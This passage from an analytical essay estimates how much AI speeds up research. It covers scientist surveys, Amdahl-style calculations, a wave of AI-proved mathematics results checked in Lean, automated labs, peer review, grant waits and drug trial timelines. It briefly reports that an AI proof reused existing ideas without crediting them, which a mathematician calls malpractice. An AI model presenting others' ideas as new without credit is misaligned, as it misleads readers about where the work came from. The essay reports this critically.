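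### More ideas than tests

About 44% of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck, rising to almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

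These answers fit the earlier example of a laboratory with more ideas than it can test, and they are some of the best evidence that such backlogs exist. But AI may not have caused them, because a funding cut or a shortage of technicians would also leave more hypotheses untested. The respondents gave their impressions and did not have to count ideas or tests. If heavy AI users are overrepresented among them, the share of all scientists with a growing backlog may be smaller than the survey suggests.

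Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

AI may be leading scientists to choose safer projects. Most respondents thought AI had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant quoted by 许, similarly worries that using AI for ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics. A laboratory that tests safer ideas would have more successes but might learn less from each, so the number of successful experiments could rise without faster progress.

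### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much more research a fixed budget could pay for, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study. If scientists everywhere made full use of current AI, output would rise to 1.96 times its present level in computer science, 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI could do every non-physical task, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. Anthropic presents these results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as predictions.

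Comparing them with the plain Amdahl ceiling requires knowing the share of time that AI takes over. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports that current AI takes over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%.

| Scenario | Share of time AI takes over | Plain Amdahl ceiling | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | 27–52% | 1.37–2.08 | 1.41 (chemistry), 1.96 (computer science), 2.02 (statistics) |
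| All non-physical tasks, laboratory sciences | About 60% | 2.5 | 3–4 |
| All non-physical tasks, computational fields | Nearly all | No fixed ceiling if there is no physical work | 15–16 |

The estimates for current AI fall within the range of plain ceilings. If no task could stand in for another, the estimates could be right only if AI did its share of the work almost instantly and almost for free. Even a little checking would then matter, because it lowers the ceiling. If AI takes over 52% of the time, the ceiling is 2.08, but it drops to 1.89 if checking takes 5% of the original time.

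In the laboratory sciences, the estimate is higher than the plain ceiling. Jones's formula, which allows for moving money to the slow tasks, can explain this. Suppose that computational research has no physical tasks. AI then does everything, and the gain equals its cost advantage over people, which would have to be about 16. With the same cost advantage, a physical share of 40% and Jones's usual θ of −1, the speedup in a laboratory science is

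S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/√16)² = 3.3

This is within Anthropic's range. With no replacement between tasks, the speedup would be only 2.3.

To reach 3.3, the laboratory would run 1.8 times as many experiments as before and do about seven times as much of everything else. That much extra analysis might not be useful, for the reasons given earlier about θ. The experiments could also cost more than in the model, which does not fully account for equipment and materials. The plain ceiling of 2.5 is therefore the safer figure for laboratory sciences unless automation also speeds up the physical work. It is also closer to the speedup of a single project.

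The estimate of 15 to 16 for computational fields would hold only if nothing else became scarce once AI did all the thinking. Codreanu names computing power, the cost of large simulations and good data as limits in these fields.

The larger gains also require AI to do everything in a research project except the physical work. About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expect AI to do entire projects independently by 2030 and about 64% by 2035, while 16% think it never will. Anthropic's logs contain early signs of more independent work. In Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, 73.3% of sessions in biology and biomedicine involved a high degree of autonomy, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. However, this autonomy was in specific tasks, not whole projects, and people who choose a specialised tool probably use it for different work.

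### What scientists expect

OpenAI asked its respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it to come sooner with AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). About half expected it three to six years sooner, which would mean it took four to seven years, a speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times.

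That is roughly what would happen if every step sped up as much as the respondents think their own work has. A speedup of 1.9 would cut ten years to 5.3. If that speedup applied only to tasks that take up five of the ten years, the discovery would take 7.6 years. Liao and colleagues report that the most common reason scientists gave for their optimism was completing research tasks faster, so some may have overlooked the steps that AI does not shorten. Others may expect AI to improve over the next ten years and shorten those steps too.

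The high level of agreement is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The 97.6% would include both someone who expected the discovery to arrive a few months early and someone who expected it next year.

### From saved hours to finished work

All three studies come from companies that sell the AI being studied, and OpenAI's study was written by three people who work for the company, one of them as a contractor. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a few AI developers hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer the developers' own questions. In *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, the research institute Ai2 makes the related criticism that AI companies release only aggregate results. Ai2 has published more than 250,000 queries from its own research tools for others to study. The companies'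 commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the large productivity gains than to doubt the findings on backlogs and checking, which do little to help sell AI.

Company authorship would matter less if the studies measured results that outsiders could check. Chris Liao, a co-author of the OpenAI study, says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers and how influential they are. Finding out would require following projects for years after the logged conversations.

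Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an earlier survey of 1,260 social scientists, comes closer by asking about several stages of research. About a fifth of the respondents regularly used coding agents. Compared with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, they had started about 10% more empirical projects in the previous six months and posted about 75% more working papers, but they had not submitted more new papers to journals.

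That pattern would fit a bottleneck late in the process, when researchers turn a draft into something a journal might accept. It would also fit a delay. The survey took place in February and March 2026, when many users had only recently adopted coding agents, and papers take a long time to reach a journal. The extra working papers are also weak evidence of a benefit, because the users chose the tools themselves and may already have been more productive. Anthropic is now running an experiment that gives randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code. If those scientists submit more papers to journals, the survey most likely came too early to show an increase.

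## Mathematics, a field without physical experiments

Mathematicians need no laboratory, patients or survey data, and a computer can check a finished proof. If experiments and checking hold back research in other fields, AI should speed up mathematics by far more than the factor of about 1.2 implied by the time savings in Google's survey of scientists. It did so in 2026, measured by famous problems solved.

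### The wave of results

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32. The recent pace is therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the average. It cannot last, because at 64 a year the other 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

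An older estimate supports the low historical rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that half of them remained unproved after about 100 years. At that rate, one problem on a list of 100 would be solved every year and a half. AI Impacts warns that several biases probably distort the figure.

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. Its unreleased model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much, the total is between $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 results. Computing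 power seriously constrains AI research but hardly limits mathematics at these prices, though some of the hardest results cost much more.

Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though finding a single counterexample might seem to suit a machine better than proving a general theorem. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the October papers.

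### What a count of famous problems misses

AI companies chose to work on famous problems, so a list of famous problems probably overstates the speedup in mathematics as a whole. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated but the gain was hard to measure. New paper submissions had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but METR could not say how valuable the additional papers were.

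Counts of newly solved problems can overstate recent progress. Over the 20 months to August 2025, 111 problems on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from open to solved, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Some of them had been solved years earlier, but the list had not been updated.

Solved problems also differ in how much mathematicians learn from them. One of the October papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Yet Leech and colleagues found little new technique in the proof, which mainly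 combines two existing methods. In two other October papers, by contrast, the model used a device from Roman Sauer's work to solve two unrelated problems, and Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

Some of the most useful mathematics solves no famous problem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that proving a well-known conjecture permanently raised his standing among mathematicians. He thinks his real achievement was two definitions that made the proof possible, but a count of solved conjectures would not include them.

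### From proof to publication in eight days

The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026. The proof covers every dimension, while mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. A formal version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, followed a day later. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

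In Lean, every definition and step has to be explicit. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It cannot check whether the formal theorem means what mathematicians intended, so a person still has to read the statement, which is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve statements to read for a set of results with a 249-page write-up. The statement of the zeta function theorem takes nine lines.

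Mathematicians have taken years to check some major proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. A journal published it in 2005, and Hales and his collaborators completed a formal proof in 2014. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians published complete accounts of it in 2006. Both proofs were unusually hard to check, Hales's because it relied on huge computer calculations. Referees also judge importance and clarity, while Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. Even with these differences, checking the local smoothing proof took a day, compared with years for the two earlier proofs.

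This changed within a few months. In February, OpenAI posted attempts at ten research problems and relied on experts' feedback to conclude that at least five were probably correct. In May, its model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. According to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI systems' answers to ten more problems and found acceptable proofs of seven. At three mathematicians per problem, grading October's 372 problems would have taken more than 1,100 mathematicians.

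For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August), people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, but the model wrote the Lean versions itself. By October, 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof. The rest still needed human readers, and *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14.

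The unit distance result came before formal checking was routine, so the wave began because the models had become better at mathematics. Formal checking then let the wave grow beyond what human referees could handle. It also makes an unreliable model more useful. OpenAI's model produced a result for about one problem in 11. A specialist who had to read 11 long arguments to find a sound one might well give up, but a proof checker can reject the other ten without taking up anyone's time.

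### When is a problem finished?

How much AI speeds up mathematics depends on whether the process ends when a proof has been checked or when other mathematicians can use its ideas. Suppose a mathematician takes 30 months to find a proof and three to write it up, referees take 12 months to check it, and colleagues take another 15 to simplify it and learn to use its ideas. If AI finds and formally checks the proof in a week (0.25 months), the theorem is established 180 times faster than the original 45 months. But if the writing and learning take as long as before, colleagues can use the ideas after 18.25 months instead of 60, which is a speedup of only 3.3.

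Many mathematicians think the later end point is the right one. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then developed through talks, discussion and simplification until it could go into a textbook. The medallists argue that AI companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field, but think AI could also speed up real understanding.

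Readers are scarce. Grossman once asked a specialist how many people could understand her work and was told "maybe 20 or 30". Formal proofs can be far too long for anyone to read. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and announced it on 20 November in four pages, with 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

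Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematics had outgrown individual understanding before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs likewise. OpenAI, which calls its manuscripts "raw research data", has already asked outside experts to organise groups to study the October results on local smoothing and two other subjects.

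András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics, but not for leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. His position fits the arithmetic, because an early proof lets the 15 months of learning begin sooner without making them longer. Early proofs could do harm if the supply of them draws readers away from studying any of them properly.

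It is harder to say whether further progress has to wait for people. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the October results to become useful once mathematicians understand the ideas in them, unless people leave that task to AI as well. AI seems able to build on its own results. Four other papers in the October batch cite the zeta function theorem. The model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two more new results from the same batch. So theorems can build on one another within days, before anyone has understood the first. Someone who wants more theorems therefore need not wait for human understanding, but for the medallists that understanding is the purpose of the work and cannot be skipped.

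### Questions, credit and journals

Choosing good questions could become the next bottleneck. On the social network Mastodon, Tao (2026) compared mathematics to a country that is short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from solving most of them. AI is using up the good problems faster than mathematicians replace them. Students also learn by working on good problems, so a shortage could affect training as well as research.

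Stating a question precisely also takes work. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems but has Lean statements for only 1,939, about 3%. The others have no exact statement that a proof checker could check a proof against.

Questions of credit take longer to settle because mathematicians have to agree on rules. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Wood says that an AI proof contained ideas very similar to ones already in the literature and did not credit them. She would call this malpractice if a person who knew the earlier work had done it. The Leiden Declaration, which had over 2,300 signatories by June, reserves credit for humans. A dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also raised concerns about whether researchers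 can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work. OpenAI has given assurances, but TNW points out that outsiders cannot verify them. If mathematicians respond by keeping their ideas to themselves, ideas could spread more slowly even as proofs are produced faster.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. A journal review that took only a month would then last about 700 times as long as the research. With a Lean proof, referees don't have to check correctness, but they still have to decide whether the result is new, interesting and readable. Etingof and Gerovitch expect papers to lose much of their value as evidence of ability, and propose that universities also consider talks, discussion and collaborative work when hiring.

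In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, puts part of the blame on habits older than AI. Gallagher thinks mathematicians had already come to value prizes and publication counts more than the substance of the work. Institutions that reward proofs will get more of them from AI, while the slow work of explaining them remains poorly rewarded.

### Which other fields could follow

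Mathematics is good evidence that not every kind of research has a low limit on how much it can be sped up. It is much weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments, because it lacks their slowest steps and its results can be checked with unusual ease and certainty.

Computer security is fairly close to mathematics, since researchers can often confirm that a flaw is real by running a program, without a physical experiment. METR found that discoveries of software flaws have also accelerated, but less for the more severe ones. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly than the number discovered. As with mathematical problems, a raw count overstates the practical effect of the acceleration.

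In the natural sciences, a proof can settle only part of a question. Alongside its result on local smoothing, OpenAI announced one on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. A proof can establish that the theory is mathematically consistent, but physicists need experiments to find out whether it describes nature correctly.

Mathematics also had a large stock of well-defined open questions, some more than a century old. Part of the 2026 wave came from working through this backlog, and once it shrinks, the pace will depend more on how quickly people or AI can find new questions worth asking. Other fields could see similar bursts where researchers have clear questions and already have the data to answer them.

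## Laboratory work, peer review and coordination

Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to test an idea in the physical world before they can rely on it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that this step is becoming the main limit on science. AI agents now produce many hypotheses and promising designs at low cost, but testing them still requires slow, expensive laboratory work. Scientists in Google's survey also reported growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

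José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Google's AI agent Co-Scientist, which had not seen the unpublished result, ranked the same explanation first of five within two days. Having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, according to the essay, but they would still have had to prove it. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. In tests on human liver cells, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist picked worked, and neither of the two Peltz picked did. Five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better, because if exactly two of the five work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time.

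### Limits of nature and limits of equipment

Many experiments can't go faster than the natural processes they study. *E. coli* bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, human cells in a dish usually need about a day, and a new generation of mice takes about ten weeks. Blekhman points out that in some mouse models of disease, researchers get their first useful result only after the animals have aged. Observing three orbits of a planet that circles its star once a year takes three years.

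Money can shorten other delays. Laboratories wait for chemicals to arrive, for a turn on a shared instrument and for someone to repeat a failed experiment. Building more telescopes and particle accelerators would also shorten the queues to use them, though at enormous cost.

Researchers can sometimes get around a natural limit by changing the experiment. Engineers heat materials to age them faster, which works if heat speeds up the same processes that wear them out in normal use. Biologists can make proteins in a mixture taken from broken-up cells, without waiting for living cells to grow. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used this cell-free method when they had GPT-5 design experiments.

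### Six rounds of experiments in six months

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to make a fluorescent test protein more cheaply. GPT-5 designed a set of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next set. The system tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

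Each mixture has to incubate for about 20 hours. If a laboratory could incubate a whole round at once, six rounds would need only five days, less than 3% of the six months. The project could therefore have gone more than 30 times faster before incubation time limited it, and most of the delay had other causes. Ginkgo's staff reformulated chemicals that the robots dispensed inaccurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Incubation times could also differ from the planned 20 hours when the laboratory was busy.

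People also loaded the machines and retested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from tests in that format. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that once GPT-5 had a web browser and the paper describing the old record, it set the new one within two months and three rounds. But the team introduced the better DNA and cell extract at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The result also covers only one protein.

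### How much faster are automated laboratories?

Most of the impressive figures for automated laboratories measure throughput. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours by running tests in parallel. *Infrastructure First* (2026) compares an automated system that can make 6,048 thin films a day with chemists, who rarely run more than about ten reactions a day by hand. The roughly 600-fold difference is not a speedup, because making a thin film and synthesising an organic compound are different tasks.

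Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Berkeley Lab, which runs the A-Lab with the University of California, says it has three robotic arms and eight furnaces and tests 100 to 200 samples a day. The gain presumably comes mainly from working in parallel and overnight, as with the chemistry system that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe.

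Automated laboratories can also reach a goal with fewer experiments, because an algorithm chooses each one based on earlier results. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that tried to measure such benefits and found a median sixfold reduction in the number of experiments. But the most common comparison was with experiments chosen at random. Few studies compared the algorithm with a human expert, who would presumably also do better than chance. Many of these studies were simulations using results from old experiments.

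Cutting the number of experiments sixfold does not always shorten a project. Suppose a random search needs 60 one-day experiments, and an algorithm needs only ten, but each depends on the result of the last. The algorithm takes ten days, while a laboratory that can run 60 experiments at once finishes the random search in one day. The algorithm saves time only if the laboratory can run fewer than six experiments at once. Choosing experiments in batches, as GPT-5 did, is a compromise between running them all at once and running them one at a time.

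### Faults, false results and cost

Automated laboratories still stop when something unexpected happens. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt work overnight, and a graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the fault remotely. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) explain that robot arms often follow fixed instructions and need every object to be in exactly the right place. They built a system for controlling an arm remotely and had people use it to deal with simulated faults, such as a dropped vial. Remote control can save a trip to the laboratory, but someone still has to be available to operate the arm.

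A fault that nobody notices can do more damage. If a robot dispenses too little liquid without reporting an error, the false result affects which experiments the algorithm chooses next. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a system for detecting such faults, notes that no person can check every sample at this scale.

The A-Lab's best-known result took far longer to check than to produce. In 2023 Berkeley Lab announced that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. *Nature* corrected the paper about two years after publishing it.

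Automated laboratories also suit only some fields. They work best where robots can repeat similar steps with a known set of ingredients. They are expensive too. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of them, and Britain has an £81 million centre, the Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans for its own automated laboratory in Britain, which would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day. Sharing can spread the cost, and Carnegie Mellon University has put more than 80 major instruments into one shared automated laboratory.

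### Replacing experiments with predictions

A reliable prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein structure, so biologists know where they may still need a laboratory measurement. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) applies the same principle in an automated laboratory, where an AI agent replaces an expensive measurement with a prediction when the uncertainty is low and otherwise runs the real test.

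Suppose predictions replace 60% of the experiments in the 100-week project, after AI has already made reading, coding and writing ten times faster. Experiments then take 14 weeks instead of 35, and the project takes 34 weeks instead of 55. The overall speedup rises from 1.82 to 2.94. This works only if the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, because one undetected error can misdirect the experiments that follow.

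There is little good evidence on how often predictions are correct. Computer predictions guided the A-Lab's choice of targets, so its 41 successes out of 58 suggest that about 71% of those predictions were right. The later correction casts doubt on this figure, which also counts every failed synthesis as a wrong prediction, although a robot may be unable to make a compound that is stable. If the 71% were correct, a laboratory that skipped the tests would be wrong about nearly three materials in ten. In biology, even a real test often gives a noisy or partial answer, so one experiment may not settle whether a prediction was right, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*.

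### Peer review

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, set a paper deadline of 6 May 2026 and scheduled its decisions for 24 September, 141 days later. Journals can take longer. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days from preprint to publication. The reviewers' work takes only a few hours of this time.

A randomised trial at another large AI conference, ICLR, tested whether AI could help reviewers. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar report that the organisers assigned 22,467 reviews to receive AI suggestions and 22,364 to a control group. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. In a blinded comparison, machine-learning researchers judged that the suggestions had improved the review in 89% of cases. Authors wrote longer replies, but the conference's acceptance decisions did not differ significantly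 between the groups.

The trial aimed to improve reviews, not to speed them up, and the longer reviews and replies probably created extra work. Most reviewers submitted two or three days before the deadline, which suggests that the conference's timetable determined when reviews arrived. If so, a tool that helped people write reviews faster would not have led to earlier decisions.

The AAAI conference went further and gave 22,977 papers a complete AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all of them in less than a day, for under $1 each. In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. About half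 of the committee members who responded said the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. AAAI did not replace any human reviewers, and the process still ran from August to November.

Reviewers have far more papers to read. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR nearly quadrupled, from 4,955 for 2023 to 19,797 for 2026, according to figures posted by root, a user of a forum on computer science papers. Language models make papers quicker to write, and AI research has also attracted many more people, but these totals don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

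Conferences can expand their reviewing capacity by requiring authors to review. When AAAI's submissions doubled to more than 30,000, it recruited over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers, and some reviewers have AI write their reviews. ICLR (2026) flagged reviews that a language model had probably written, along with papers that cited nonexistent publications. For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major AI conference. It will randomly reject papers from authors who exceed their limit.

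### Waiting for money and permission

A biomedical research group often waits longer for money than for reviewers. Blekhman says a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most proposals also need years of revision and resubmission. Suppose the 100-week project starts with a wait of 65 weeks, or about 15 months. The table compares this with a four-week wait, which Blekhman gives as an example of what would help. The speedups are relative to the slowest case.

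| Wait for the grant | Without AI | Reading, coding and writing 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 65 weeks | 165 weeks | 120 weeks (1.38 times as fast) |
| 4 weeks | 104 weeks (1.59 times as fast) | 59 weeks (2.80 times as fast) |

A quick grant decision would help this project more than AI does. The wait for a decision affects a whole laboratory less if it has several grants, because its staff can work on other projects in the meantime. The new project still finishes later, but the number of projects the laboratory completes each year may hardly change.

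AI may be making the wait for grants longer. Scientists now use it to write more and more grant applications, according to Google DeepMind, and good writing no longer helps funders tell strong proposals from weak ones. If a funder with a fixed budget receives twice as many applications, the success rate halves, and groups need on average twice as many attempts to win each grant. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which could improve its choices but also take time.

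Permissions and training add further delays. According to Blekhman, ethics approval for research on people and animals, biosafety approval for work with pathogens, contracts for sharing data and materials, and access to protected genetic data all take many months. Visas for foreign trainees can take months or years, and training a scientist to work independently takes years. These figures are rough and presumably vary a great deal between universities and countries.

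AI can fill in many of the forms, but this is often a small part of the delay. Suppose a scientist spends two days on a request for data and the owner's lawyers take three months to answer. Completing the paperwork instantly would save only two days. Google DeepMind expects that AI agents with secure access to sensitive data could finish in days an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work. If so, the three-month wait would take up nearly the whole project.

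### Can institutions remove the delays?

To show how little AI affects the pace of biomedical research, Blekhman gives a hypothetical example in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up only 5% of a project. That figure leaves out analysis and writing, which AI also speeds up. Hebenstreit and colleagues put cognitive work at 73%, but their figure includes waiting for ethics approval and publication. The share that current AI can shorten probably lies between these two figures.

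Institutions could shorten many of these delays. Blekhman wants funders to decide faster, and universities to speed up approvals and invest in shared equipment and technical staff. Google DeepMind proposes that public laboratories rent out bench space and instrument time to researchers who need to test predictions. It has also set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its AI helped generate.

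Shorter waits usually require spare capacity. Suppose a laboratory has one instrument that is busy 90% of the time. In a simple queueing model, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is nine times the average running time. Adding a second identical instrument cuts the average wait to about a quarter of the running time and leaves each instrument busy only 45% of the time. The average time from submitting a job to getting its result falls by a factor of about eight. The same reasoning applies to ethics committees and contract lawyers, so a university that tries to keep them fully occupied will have long queues.

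Some delays come from useful checks. Ethics committees protect patients and animals, and peer reviewers catch errors. An institution can sometimes keep the check and remove most of the wait by approving a standard procedure in advance, as Capable did for its 24-hour laboratory.

Blekhman expects such changes to take time. He compares AI with earlier information technology, in which firms invested heavily for more than a decade before productivity rose in the late 1990s. The gains came only after they had reorganised work and retrained staff. A startup like Capable can design its laboratory around short waits from the start, but a university has to change rules and contracts that many people depend on.

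## Clinical trials and drug approval

Before doctors can prescribe a new drug, its maker has to test it in people and a regulator has to approve it. These steps take about as long as all the laboratory work before them. AI can help a company choose a drug and plan its trials, but it cannot make patients respond sooner.

### From candidate drug to approval

A drug company starts with discovery, the search for a molecule that acts on a disease. It then tests the best candidate in cells and animals (the preclinical stage). In the US, the company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials measure the benefit in several hundred to several thousand. The company then sends its results to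 the FDA for review.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long each stage of drug development takes.

| Stage | Length (months) | Time until the next stage starts (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
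| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 (to approval) |
| **Total** | 147.2 | 117.1 |

The times in the second column are shorter because companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, and on average this overlap outweighs any gaps between phases. These figures are inputs to a cost model, and the overlaps are rough. In every disease area, the next phase starts after the same fraction of the current one, which suggests that Sertkaya and colleagues applied a fixed ratio.

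The total of 7.2 years from phase 1 to approval agrees well with direct measurements. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) is based on the dates for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Approval came a median of 7.0 years after the application to start human testing for drugs in at least one FDA programme for speeding up development, and 8.3 years after it for the rest. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer figure of 10.5 years for 2011–2020, which is the sum of the separate stages with no overlap.

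None of these figures includes discovery. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives an older estimate of 4.5 years, or 54 months, for that stage. Adding this to the 117.1 months gives about 171 months, a little over 14 years. The table applies Amdahl's law to that total.

| Change | Months to approval | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 1 |
| Discovery takes no time | 117 | 1.46 |
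| Discovery and preclinical work take no time | 86 | 1.99 |
| FDA review takes no time | 155 | 1.10 |
| Trials take half as long | 136 | 1.26 |
| Discovery and preclinical work take no time, and trials take half as long | 51 | 3.35 |

Instant discovery would save four and a half years but would less than double the speed. The third row is optimistic, since preclinical work includes animal studies. The table also covers a single successful drug, but about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. Better candidates could therefore raise the number of approvals without making any one of them arrive sooner.

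### Getting a trial started

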